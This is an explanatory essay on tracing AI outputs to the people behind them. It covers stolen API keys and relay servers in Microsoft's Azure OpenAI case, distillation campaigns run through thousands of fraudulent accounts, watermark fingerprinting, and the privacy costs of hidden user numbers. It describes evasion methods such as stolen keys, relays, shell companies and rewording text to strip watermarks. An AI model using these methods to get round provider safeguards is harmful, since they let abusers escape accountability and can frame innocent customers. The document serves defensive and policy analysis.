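In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images with Azure OpenAI, its service for selling access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), thieves had taken the keys from paying customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. An investigator who traced an image only as far as the account would have blamed a customer whose key had been stolen.

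An Azure API key is a random string of 52 letters and digits, and a thief can use it as easily as the customer can. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves run programs to find them. Microsoft does not know how the group got every key, but its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes credentials collected from public sources.

The group also hid its users. They typed image descriptions into a program called de3u, which sent them to a relay server. The relay forwarded each request to Microsoft with a stolen key and sent back the image. Microsoft's records could therefore lead to the relay and the customer whose key was stolen, but not directly to the user. The relay also logged prompts, so the people selling access had records that might have helped identify the buyers. The group's system could also replace an image's Content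 Credentials, which named Azure OpenAI as the source, with other metadata.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unknown people, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on. After the filings became public in January 2025, members speculated about one another's real names in channels Microsoft was monitoring, and some suspected members e-mailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, apparently living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom it accuses of building or supplying the tools. In the complaint, Microsoft gives no real names for the users it accuses of making abusive images of celebrities, four of whom appear only under aliases.

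A stolen key can also make one victim look like another victim's attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Tracing the attack to the key's owner would have led the retailer to another victim of the same criminals.

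### One key for thousands of users

In the romance scam example, the account may belong to a firm whose app serves many people. Anthropic (2025) found such a service after a lead from an independent researcher: a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that was marketed to romance scammers. The bot offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with "high EQ" (emotional intelligence). A match in Anthropic's logs would lead to the account behind the bot, but Anthropic would probably need the operator's records to identify the user who requested the message.

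Honest apps can make the person easier to find. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that apps attach a safety identifier to each request, such as a hash of the user's email address. OpenAI can use the hash to link requests from the same user without learning who that is, and the app's operator can use it to look the person up.

OpenAI does not require apps to send these identifiers, but it may suspend an entire organization that doesn't send them if it detects suspicious activity on its cybersecurity models. If the organization does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI providers, describes a similar arrangement in *User tracking*. Requests without a user identifier share one identity, so a single user's violation can get the whole account blocked.

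The identifiers are only as reliable as the app that sends them. A blocked user can open a new account with the app and get a new identifier, unless the app prevents it. The operator of a bot for scammers could make up identifiers.

Some resellers are anonymous or have closed, which leaves investigators with nobody to ask. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to well-known models through the seller's own keys or credits. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them, only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the paper was written. Researchers had used these services for 187 academic papers, often from countries where the official services are unavailable, so using one is not a sign of bad intent. Customers also may not get the model they pay for. Of 24 model connections tested at three of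 the services, 11 failed a test of whether the advertised model was answering.

People can also use a model through somebody else's account without knowing it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. The requests went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If one of these customers had used a reply in a scam, Anthropic's logs would have led to a fake account in another country. Investigators would then have had to connect that account to Moonshot and get Moonshot's records to find the customer, who believed Kimi had written the reply.

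### One organization with thousands of accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but a competitor can also send another company's model huge numbers of questions and train on the answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 700 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own.

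| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

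Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. During MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours nearly half of the campaign's traffic had moved to it. This suggests that someone was coordinating the accounts.

But evidence that accounts are linked does not show whose they are. The companies bought access from resellers, and a reseller may use the same payment cards and request timing for unrelated customers' accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. In a later campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shared payments and timing may therefore identify only the reseller. The metadata that matched individual employees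 is better evidence against a particular company, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic has described it only in general terms.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) have since made similar accusations against all three companies and several more in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own findings. They recommend that model providers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records, because the campaigns spread their requests across several services. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of another campaign but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

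Banning accounts does little if the organization behind them can get new ones. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind suspicious accounts so that it can act against all the accounts together.

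### What many accounts do to a fingerprinting code

Multiple accounts are also a problem for collusion-resistant watermarks. The collusion bound c counts codewords, not people, so if each of the 24,000 accounts had its own codeword, a single organization that mixed their outputs would count as 24,000 colluders. With a million customers and an error probability of one in a thousand, Tardos's original formula gives a code length of

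100 × 24,000² × 21 ≈ 1.2 trillion bits

The 16 million exchanges could not hold such a code. Each answer would need about 75,000 positions, and in Cohen and colleagues' scheme, each position takes a block of text. At 50 tokens per block, each answer would have to be nearly four million tokens long.

Anthropic did not need a code in this case, because it started from accounts in its own records. A code would be more useful against a spam business that mixes text from thousands of accounts and whose chats the provider has deleted.

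The provider can make c much smaller by giving each verified customer one codeword, however many accounts the customer opens. If the 24,000 accounts had belonged to three companies with one codeword each, and the companies had pooled all their outputs, the formula would give 18,900 bits. If a company mixed only the outputs of its own accounts, the mixture would contain only one codeword, and a plain user number would be enough.

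The provider could assign one codeword to all the accounts of unverified customers that it has linked through payments, network addresses or timing. It must do this before the accounts generate text, because it can't change the mark afterwards.

If the provider discovers the link later, it can still add up the accounts' scores. Over m positions, the colluders' joint score under Tardos's scoring rises by about m/π, while chance moves the sum of c innocent users' scores by about √(cm). The guilty group stands out once m/π is several times larger than √(cm), so the required length grows with c instead of c². For 24,000 accounts, that is still roughly 10 million positions. The provider also has to choose the accounts using other evidence, because the sum of the 24,000 highest scores would be high by chance.

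Linking accounts wrongly can hurt innocent people. If a provider gives all the students in a dormitory the same codeword because they share a network address, and one of them runs a scam, the watermark points equally to all of them. The mathematical protection against false accusations no longer helps, because it depends on innocent users having codewords of their own.

### What an identity check would have to establish

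Giving each customer one codeword works only if the provider knows that a new customer is real and doesn't already have a codeword under another name. An e-mail address and a working payment card don't establish this. The first group of accounts in Alibaba's campaign used disposable e-mail addresses, virtual cards and home internet connections that hid where the requests came from. The provider would have to check an official document, make sure it belongs to the person presenting it, and compare that person with existing customers.

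Anthropic checks customers more selectively. It has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. It can also require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. These checks may be enough to break up a network of fake accounts. But with a fingerprinting code, the check would have to come before a customer's first output, because earlier text would carry the codeword of an unverified account.

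Checking a company's registration may not reveal who controls it. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company that does not disclose its connection to MiniMax. A provider that verified only the shell company would give it a separate codeword. To avoid this, the provider would have to find out who owns the company, and perhaps who pays its bills.

Even a perfect identity check shows only who opened the account. Azure customers had to give accurate names, locations and contact details, but this did not stop thieves from using their keys. A reseller can also pass every check and then serve thousands of people whom the provider knows nothing about.

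### Framing an innocent customer

Someone might also frame another customer by using that customer's API key. The text then carries the victim's genuine watermark, and the request appears in the victim's log. A better watermark can't prevent this, because the watermark already identifies the account correctly.

With a forged watermark, by contrast, the victim's account never produced the text. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee against accidental accusations, but it assumes that the innocent user's key had no influence on the text. It does not cover someone who studies the victim's marked texts and imitates them.

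Undetectable watermarks offer better protection because people without the key can't learn the pattern from examples. This helps the scheme by Cohen and colleagues protect innocent users from colluders. Colluders could often mislead the decoders of the simpler watermarks that Batorski and colleagues tested.

Even a mark that nobody can imitate may stay in a text after somebody changes the text's meaning. Suppose Eva has a chatbot write a long warning about romance scams, and somebody else deletes the word "never" from its advice about sending money. A watermark that survives small edits still points to Eva. A digital signature avoids this problem because changing one word makes it invalid, but a scammer can get rid of it just as easily.

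The provider can clear Eva if it still has her conversation, because the log contains the original wording. If it finds no similar text in a complete log, the watermark may be a forgery. But a watermark is most useful after the provider has deleted the conversation, when it can no longer make this comparison.

A complete log doesn't clear the victim of a stolen key, because it records the thief's requests under the victim's account. Investigators need other evidence, such as a sudden change in where the requests came from, or a copy of the key that appeared in public code before the abuse began.

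### What a trace is good enough for

A one-in-a-million risk of false accusation covers only errors in tracing a text to an account. If one in 50 abusive requests came through a stolen key, one in 50 correct traces of abusive requests would lead to the victim of the theft, however good the watermark was. How much this matters depends on what someone does with the result.

Even an uncertain trace is useful as a lead, because the provider can check it against other records before acting on it. In Microsoft's case, the accounts belonged to innocent companies, but investigating them revealed the thefts and the group behind them.

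If a key may have been stolen, the provider can replace it without deciding who is to blame. This temporarily interrupts the customer's service, but it protects the customer from further abuse and a large bill.

Suspending the customer requires better evidence. In Azure OpenAI, software first flags harmful content or suspicious patterns, and then an authorized employee may review the prompts and outputs. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft e-mails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access, except in cases of severe or repeated abuse. That chance is especially important when a thief may have used the key, because the customer may know where its own requests come from and who had access.

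Microsoft doesn't need to prove who typed the prompts before it suspends an account. Its customer agreement makes customers responsible for misuse by their users, so a company can lose access because of something one employee or app user did. Blocking a single user is fairer to everyone else, but a mistake may be hard to correct. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI blocks a user's safety identifier when it is highly confident of a violation, and currently has no way to unblock one.

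Prosecutors charge a person or a company, so they have to show who controlled the account when it produced the text. The customer's name, e-mail address and card number may all match and still prove little, because a fraudster can sign up with somebody else's details. Better corroboration comes from evidence that the account holder did not supply, such as files on a seized computer, records from an internet provider, or money from victims arriving in the suspect's bank account. In the Maine case, for example, agents checked what the suspect had said in undercover chats with military recruiters.

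Microsoft's complaint relies on this kind of evidence, connecting the four people it names to websites, code and stolen credentials that they allegedly controlled or could use. The e-mails from suspected members are weaker evidence because the senders had an obvious reason to blame somebody else. When Microsoft named the four people, it was still preparing to refer the case to prosecutors. It had also dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complications if criminal proceedings followed.

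Prosecutors usually also have to prove what the person knew or intended. An employee may have written part of a program without knowing that a colleague would use it in a scam. In the Cambodian scam operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2026, some of the people typing the messages may have been trafficking victims. Identifying them could help the police find the organizers, but charging them as willing scammers could punish people the organizers had forced to work.

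## What does tracing cost in privacy, and what do laws require?

The methods that lead police to a romance scammer also work on people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A worker might ask a chatbot to translate a complaint about her employer, or to reword it so that colleagues don't recognize her style. If the chatbot hides a user number in the text, anyone who can read the number and look it up will find her account.

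Sometimes the file itself contains a person's name. The human rights group WITNESS examines this danger in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (2026). Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one of its scenarios, about a documentary filmmaker who uses production software that supports Content Credentials because her distributors require it. When she installed the software, she entered her name, e-mail address and country, and by default it attaches her account details to every file she exports. The option to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organizing without official recognition, then sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organization abroad, but the file still contains her name.

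The filmmaker is from one of seven fictional scenarios in WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), a report that about thirty experts reviewed. The scenarios show how existing features could expose someone, but not how often this happens.

Leaving out names may not keep a source anonymous. In another scenario, an organization that documents war crimes keeps its name out of footage from a conflict zone. The files still show which tool signed them, and the organization uses the same tool for material it publishes under its own name. Few other people in the region use that tool, so a government that compares the two collections can work out who filmed the footage. Checking a file's credentials can also leave a trace, because some software contacts an outside server, which may record the viewer's network address and the time.

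WITNESS also warns that a rule about how people made a file can turn into a rule about who made it. Without any change to the C2PA standard, a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry valid credentials. WITNESS thinks the more likely danger in the near term is a well-meaning regulator who makes credentials compulsory without understanding what personal data they can carry. Techdirt goes further and predicts that identity requirements are close to inevitable once marking is compulsory, but the scenarios cannot establish that.

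### Tracking dots in color printers

Color laser printers are a precedent for tracing outputs to their source. Many of them print a pattern of yellow dots, each about a tenth of a millimeter wide, on every page. The dots encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time. The pattern repeats across the page, so a scrap of it may be enough to read the code.

According to EFF, a digital rights group, manufacturers developed the marks at the request of the US Secret Service, which wanted to catch people who copied banknotes. Investigators would read the serial number from a forged note and use customer records to find the printer's owner. A user number in AI text works the same way, since an investigator reads the number from the text and then looks up the user in customer records.

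The public learned about the dots in October 2004 from a Dutch investigation. *Secret code added to most colour prints* (EDRi, 2004) reports that a police spokesman confirmed using the marks successfully but gave no details. Anonymous sources said that the railway police were investigating a gang suspected of forging train tickets. *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* (Canton, 2008) describes how two officers visited a distributor to find out who had bought the printer. The distributor's records showed only which batch it had arrived in, so the officers left with sales information on about 100 printers, most of whose buyers presumably had nothing to do with the forgeries.

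The investigation also shows how people can find new uses for a tracing system. The dots were meant for tracing forged money, but the police used them to trace train tickets. In 2025, card collectors used the dates in the dots to show that supposed Pokémon prototypes from the 1990s were printed in 2024. That use did little harm to anyone's privacy, but the same dots could help identify the author of an anonymous pamphlet.

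The best-known case is weaker evidence. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret National Security Agency report, and the FBI arrested Reality Winner for leaking it. Fortune (2017) reports that Robert Graham, who runs a security firm, read the printer's serial number and the date, 9 May 2017, from the dots in the scan. But the FBI's affidavit does not mention the dots. According to a court filing quoted by Bitdefender, the government found six people who had printed the report, and only a check of their desk computers showed Winner's e-mail contact with a news outlet. EFF considers it quite possible that the dots played no role.

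Graham used EFF's decoding tool and had no help from the manufacturer. Outsiders had worked out the code in 2005, after it had been in use for about two decades. Anyone with a suitable scan could then read the serial number, but they still needed other records to connect it to a person.

### The case for a hidden user number

Zhu, Huang and Wan (2026), in *QuantileMark*, propose a text watermark that carries a user number, so that providers can trace harmful text, such as disinformation, to the user responsible. They defend it against the charge of surveillance by arguing that the mark is harmless as long as the user keeps the text private. If the text spreads, outsiders can't identify the user from the number, because only the provider has the database that links it to a person. Reading the number also requires the secret key and access to the model.

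QuantileMark treats customers more equally than some older watermarks do. Suppose an older watermark divides the vocabulary into four sets, one for each value of the next two bits of the user number, and one token has a probability of 80%. Customers whose number calls for the set with that token get normal text, while the others get a less natural word. QuantileMark instead divides the range of probabilities into four equal parts. The 80% token fills three of these parts and a fifth of the fourth, so every two-bit value can produce it.

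This matters for privacy as well as quality, because the number a customer is assigned should not make them easier to trace than others. In tests with 24-bit numbers and 300 tokens, QuantileMark read 98.9% of the bits correctly when the model continued web texts and 95.0% when it answered questions. The older MPAC method read 97.0% and 87.7% correctly.

A user number could replace a log of everything customers write, which is more intrusive because it may include questions about an illness or a divorce. A thief who stole only the list matching numbers to accounts would learn who the customers were, but not what they had asked.

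That advantage disappears if the provider also keeps the conversations, which it might well want to do because some kinds of editing damage the number. QuantileMark still read 97.1% of the bits correctly after a fifth of the tokens were replaced with synonyms, but only 87.1% after a tenth were deleted. That is probably too low to recover most 24-bit numbers in full, while a log search could still find a long message with that many deletions. While the log exists, the number adds little to what the provider can find out. Once the log is deleted, the number may be the only remaining link between a text and its author, which makes it more useful to an investigator and more dangerous to a whistleblower.

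### Subpoenas, breaches and changes of policy

As Zhu and colleagues point out, a mark in a text exposes nobody while the text stays private, but the author does not always control whether it does. Someone may forward a confidential e-mail, or a newspaper may publish a letter from a source. Whistleblowers cannot protect themselves by keeping their texts private, because they write to share what they know.

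An employer or a stalker who has only the text probably can't use the number to identify the user, but a government may be able to order the provider to read the mark and look up the account. OpenAI already received a warrant in 2025 to find an account from a prompt and its replies. If the text carries a user number, a similar request could succeed even after the company has deleted the chat. Legal protection for users varies by country, and a large provider may receive orders from many governments.

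If a data breach exposed both the watermark key and the customer list, thieves could try to identify who wrote texts published years earlier. With QuantileMark, they would also need the model. A similar model might work, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this systematically. Unlike a stolen password, a user number cannot be changed once other people have copied the text that contains it.

Someone who stole the key but not the customer list could still identify the worker. Suppose she used the same account to polish a blog post under her own name. Anyone with the key and the model could see that the post and the anonymous complaint contain the same number, and so connect the complaint to her name, just as the signing tool identified the organization in the WITNESS scenario.

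A change of policy can weaken privacy even if nothing is stolen. Zhu and colleagues write that providers must use tracing strictly for safety and legal compliance and have strong privacy policies, but new owners can change those policies, and a new law can override them. Texts written under the old policy would still carry their numbers, and the provider could trace them as long as it had the key and the list.

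Hidden marks also burden people unequally. A scammer who knows about the watermark can have another model reword every message, while a worker who has never heard of it will probably leave it in place. Researchers at TU Dresden published a tool in 2018 that hides printer codes under additional dots, but it helps only people who know their printer prints the codes.

Almost no one who received a user number would ever be part of an investigation. OpenAI received 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, or about one for every eight million weekly users. That count understates how often tracing would help, because the company's own investigators would use the user numbers too.

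### What the laws require

The main rules in Europe, California and China all require hidden marks on AI content, but none requires the mark to contain a user's name.

| Rule | In force | What the hidden mark must show | What the rule adds about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | That AI generated or altered the content | No duty to identify them |
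| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | The provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier | The public detection tool must not reveal personal data |
| China's labeling measures | 1 September 2025 | That AI generated the content, the provider's name or code, and a content number | Providers must keep user records in some cases |

The EU AI Act requires providers to make outputs "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A zero-bit watermark like Claude's can meet this requirement without revealing anything about the user.

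Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way to show compliance. Where a file format allows metadata, signatories must record whether AI made or changed the content. The Code encourages them to add the name of the system, the company and the time, "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If personal information is strictly necessary, or a user asks to include it, the provider must follow data protection law and should preferably store that information in a separate field.

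In comments on the second draft, WITNESS (2026) asked for a rule that metadata marks contain no personal information by default, but the final Code only encourages providers to leave such information out. WITNESS also wanted an explicit right to remove personal data from a file's history. The final text tells AI providers to preserve existing metadata marks when users upload a file, with an exception for "legitimate processing" that may or may not cover such a removal. If the filmmaker used an AI tool to clean up the sound in her clip, her name might remain in the metadata.

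Under the Code, logging is an "optional supplementary measure" that may suit text, which has no metadata. These logs should cover only the output, and providers should give users control over what the logs contain and how long they are kept. The Code also rules out reading this as "a general commitment to log, monitor, or retain prompts". Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the Code does not explain in detail how private logging should work.

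A log that contains only outputs can show that a provider's model wrote a love letter, but it can't identify the account. A scammer who controlled the log would also have reason to turn it off. Investigators would therefore still depend on the separate records that providers keep for security and abuse prevention, if data protection law allows those records.

Under another part of the Code, if a watermark contains additional information, signatories must include it in the detection results. Read literally, this would make a public detector display the user number, and anyone could then check whether two texts came from the same account. Data protection law would probably prevent that, but the conflict gives providers a reason to leave user numbers out of watermarks.

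California deals with this problem more directly. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the state's law covers services with more than a million monthly users that create or alter images, video or audio, so it could apply to a fake portrait but not to the scammer's love letters. The law distinguishes information about the AI system from "personal provenance data", which the California Legislature defined to include unique information about a device, system or service that is "reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user".

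TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that the public detection tool must withhold personal provenance data. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) also bars the provider from keeping such data from files that people submit to the tool. This protects a journalist who checks a source's picture. The European Code similarly requires providers to delete submitted content immediately after the check.

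The unique identifier is harder to classify. A random number by itself contains no information about the user, but a provider that stores it with an account can link the two. The requirements for the hidden mark and the detection tool don't oblige the provider to keep that record, but they don't clearly forbid it either. One possible innocent explanation for the identifier in Microsoft's pictures is that Microsoft includes it partly to comply with California's law.

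SB 1000, a California bill, would delete the term "personal provenance data" from the state's law and widen the law to all generative AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. A separate amendment, *California Assembly Bill 853*, extends the law to cameras. For models first produced for sale in the state from 2028, manufacturers must let users include hidden information about a recording's origin. If the filmmaker noticed the setting, she could then choose not to include this information.

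China's rules come closest to a complete tracing system. The *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require a content number in the file's metadata, though this number need not identify the user. But if a user asks for a version without a visible label, the provider must make the user accept responsibility for labeling it, and must keep a log with information about that user for at least six months. Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number. If the provider links the content number to the user's record, the police can trace a picture to a verified person. But the labeling measures do not require providers to keep such a record for every picture.

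### Random identifiers

A provider can trace outputs and still limit the damage from misuse by giving every output a new random number and storing the matching accounts in a separate table. Someone who stole the watermark key could then read the numbers, but could not tell from them that the worker's blog post and her complaint came from the same account. Once the provider deleted an output's entry from the table, the number in that output would no longer identify an account.

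Giving each answer its own number, rather than each user a fixed one, requires little extra text. If 1.2 billion users each requested ten answers a day and the provider kept its table for 30 days, 360 billion numbers would be in use. By Li and colleagues' formula, identifying one of them with a one-in-a-million risk of a false accusation takes 40.4 nats of entropy, compared with 34.7 for a fixed user number. At 0.5 nats per token, the minimum length rises from about 70 tokens to about 81.

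More importantly, investigators can't combine evidence across messages if each one has a different user number. A scammer's greetings may each be too short to identify anyone, but their evidence adds up if they all carry the same number. Fingerprinting codes have the same problem, because they need many passages marked with the same codeword. A number that changes once a month would be a compromise, since it would let investigators combine messages from the same month but make it harder to connect texts written years apart.

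Microsoft's identifiers for pictures already follow part of this design, though it remains unclear whether the company keeps the table.

Google does something similar for photographs taken with the Pixel 10 phone, which uses a new signing certificate for each picture (Paquin, 2026, *Privacy for C2PA signers*). People can't tell from the certificates that two pictures came from the same phone, but the organization that issued the certificates can still recognize each one.

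Paquin built prototypes that hide the signer from the issuer as well. In one, a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, shows that a trusted organization certified the signer and that nobody has changed the file. This could let a news agency publish a photographer's picture without being able to reveal who took it, even under a court order. Current software for checking credentials can't read these proofs. They also leave an investigator with nothing to look up, so they are better suited to journalists who want to authenticate their own recordings than to providers who want to trace abuse.

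### Short retention

Deleting the table after a fixed period protects users from later breaches, subpoenas and policy changes, because neither thieves nor the users' own government can obtain a deleted record.

A 30-day limit would hinder an investigator in the same way that deleted chats do. After a long romance scam, only the latest messages would be traceable. A six-month limit would cover more of the relationship, but would also expose every other customer for six times as long.

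A provider won't need to delete records to save on storage costs. An entry with a number, an account and a time fits in 32 bytes. Twelve billion answers a day would add 384 gigabytes to the table, or about 140 terabytes over a year, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. Users therefore have to rely on a deletion rule and on the provider following it.

AI companies already set such limits for conversations, such as OpenAI's 30 days for deleted chats, but legal obligations can override them.

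A provider could also change its watermark key every month and destroy the old one. Nobody could then read the user numbers in older texts, even with a forgotten copy of the table. But the European Code requires a new detector to recognize content that the provider marked earlier. The provider would therefore have to keep the key for the mark that identifies AI text and use a separate key, which it could destroy, for the user number. Fu and Russell's two-mark design would allow this in principle.

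### Tracing only under a court order

A company can promise not to identify a user to the authorities unless a judge approves. This protects users from informal police requests, and the judge can refuse a request that would expose thousands of people to find one suspect. But the investigator has to gather enough evidence for a court order, which may delay the investigation by days or weeks, or much longer if the company is in another country.

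OpenAI's policy on government requests is a limited version of this, since it does not stop OpenAI from searching its own records. If OpenAI needed a judge's approval for those searches, its investigators would have had to get it before connecting articles on African news sites to a ChatGPT account, and many scams would continue while investigators waited for approval.

A promise of this kind doesn't protect anyone if a thief steals what the provider uses to trace texts. It also protects dissidents only as well as the courts do, and a government that jails journalists may easily get a court order to identify one. The provider can also abandon the promise, since it still has everything it needs to trace a text.

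### Splitting the tracing key

Cryptography can remove that ability from any single organization. The provider would encrypt each entry in the table and split the decryption key among parties such as itself, a court and an independent privacy body, so that any two of them could decrypt an entry together.

Adi Shamir's secret sharing, from 1979, shows how this works. Suppose the secret is 7. The provider picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

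y = 7 + 3x

The three parties receive the points at x = 1, 2 and 3, where y is 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so any two parties can combine theirs and find that the line crosses the y-axis at 7, which is the secret. A party with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because a line can be drawn from that point to any value on the axis. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with only one point.

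The parties should not assemble the whole key for an investigation, because anyone who saw it could decrypt the entire table. In threshold decryption, each party instead uses its share of the key to calculate a partial result for one entry. Combining two partial results reveals the account in that entry and leaves the rest of the table encrypted.

A thief who broke into one organization would then get nothing useful, and neither would a government that sent a subpoena only to the provider. New owners couldn't start tracing people on their own. The protection fails if two of the parties conspire, or if one government controls both the court and the privacy body. Placing the shares in different countries would make either harder, but would also slow legitimate requests.

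Of the four designs, this one hinders investigators the most. Every trace needs the agreement of a second organization, even when a victim is about to send money. If two parties lose their shares, nobody can trace anything. The provider's staff could no longer look up a user number to ban a scammer within minutes.

Cryptographers have known how to do this for decades, but no major AI provider is known to have built it for tracing outputs. It would also require outside audits, because the provider sees each account when it creates the entry and could secretly keep an unencrypted copy. The audits would need to cover the provider's ordinary logs too, because if those store the text next to the account, an employee can search for the text and find the account without the key.
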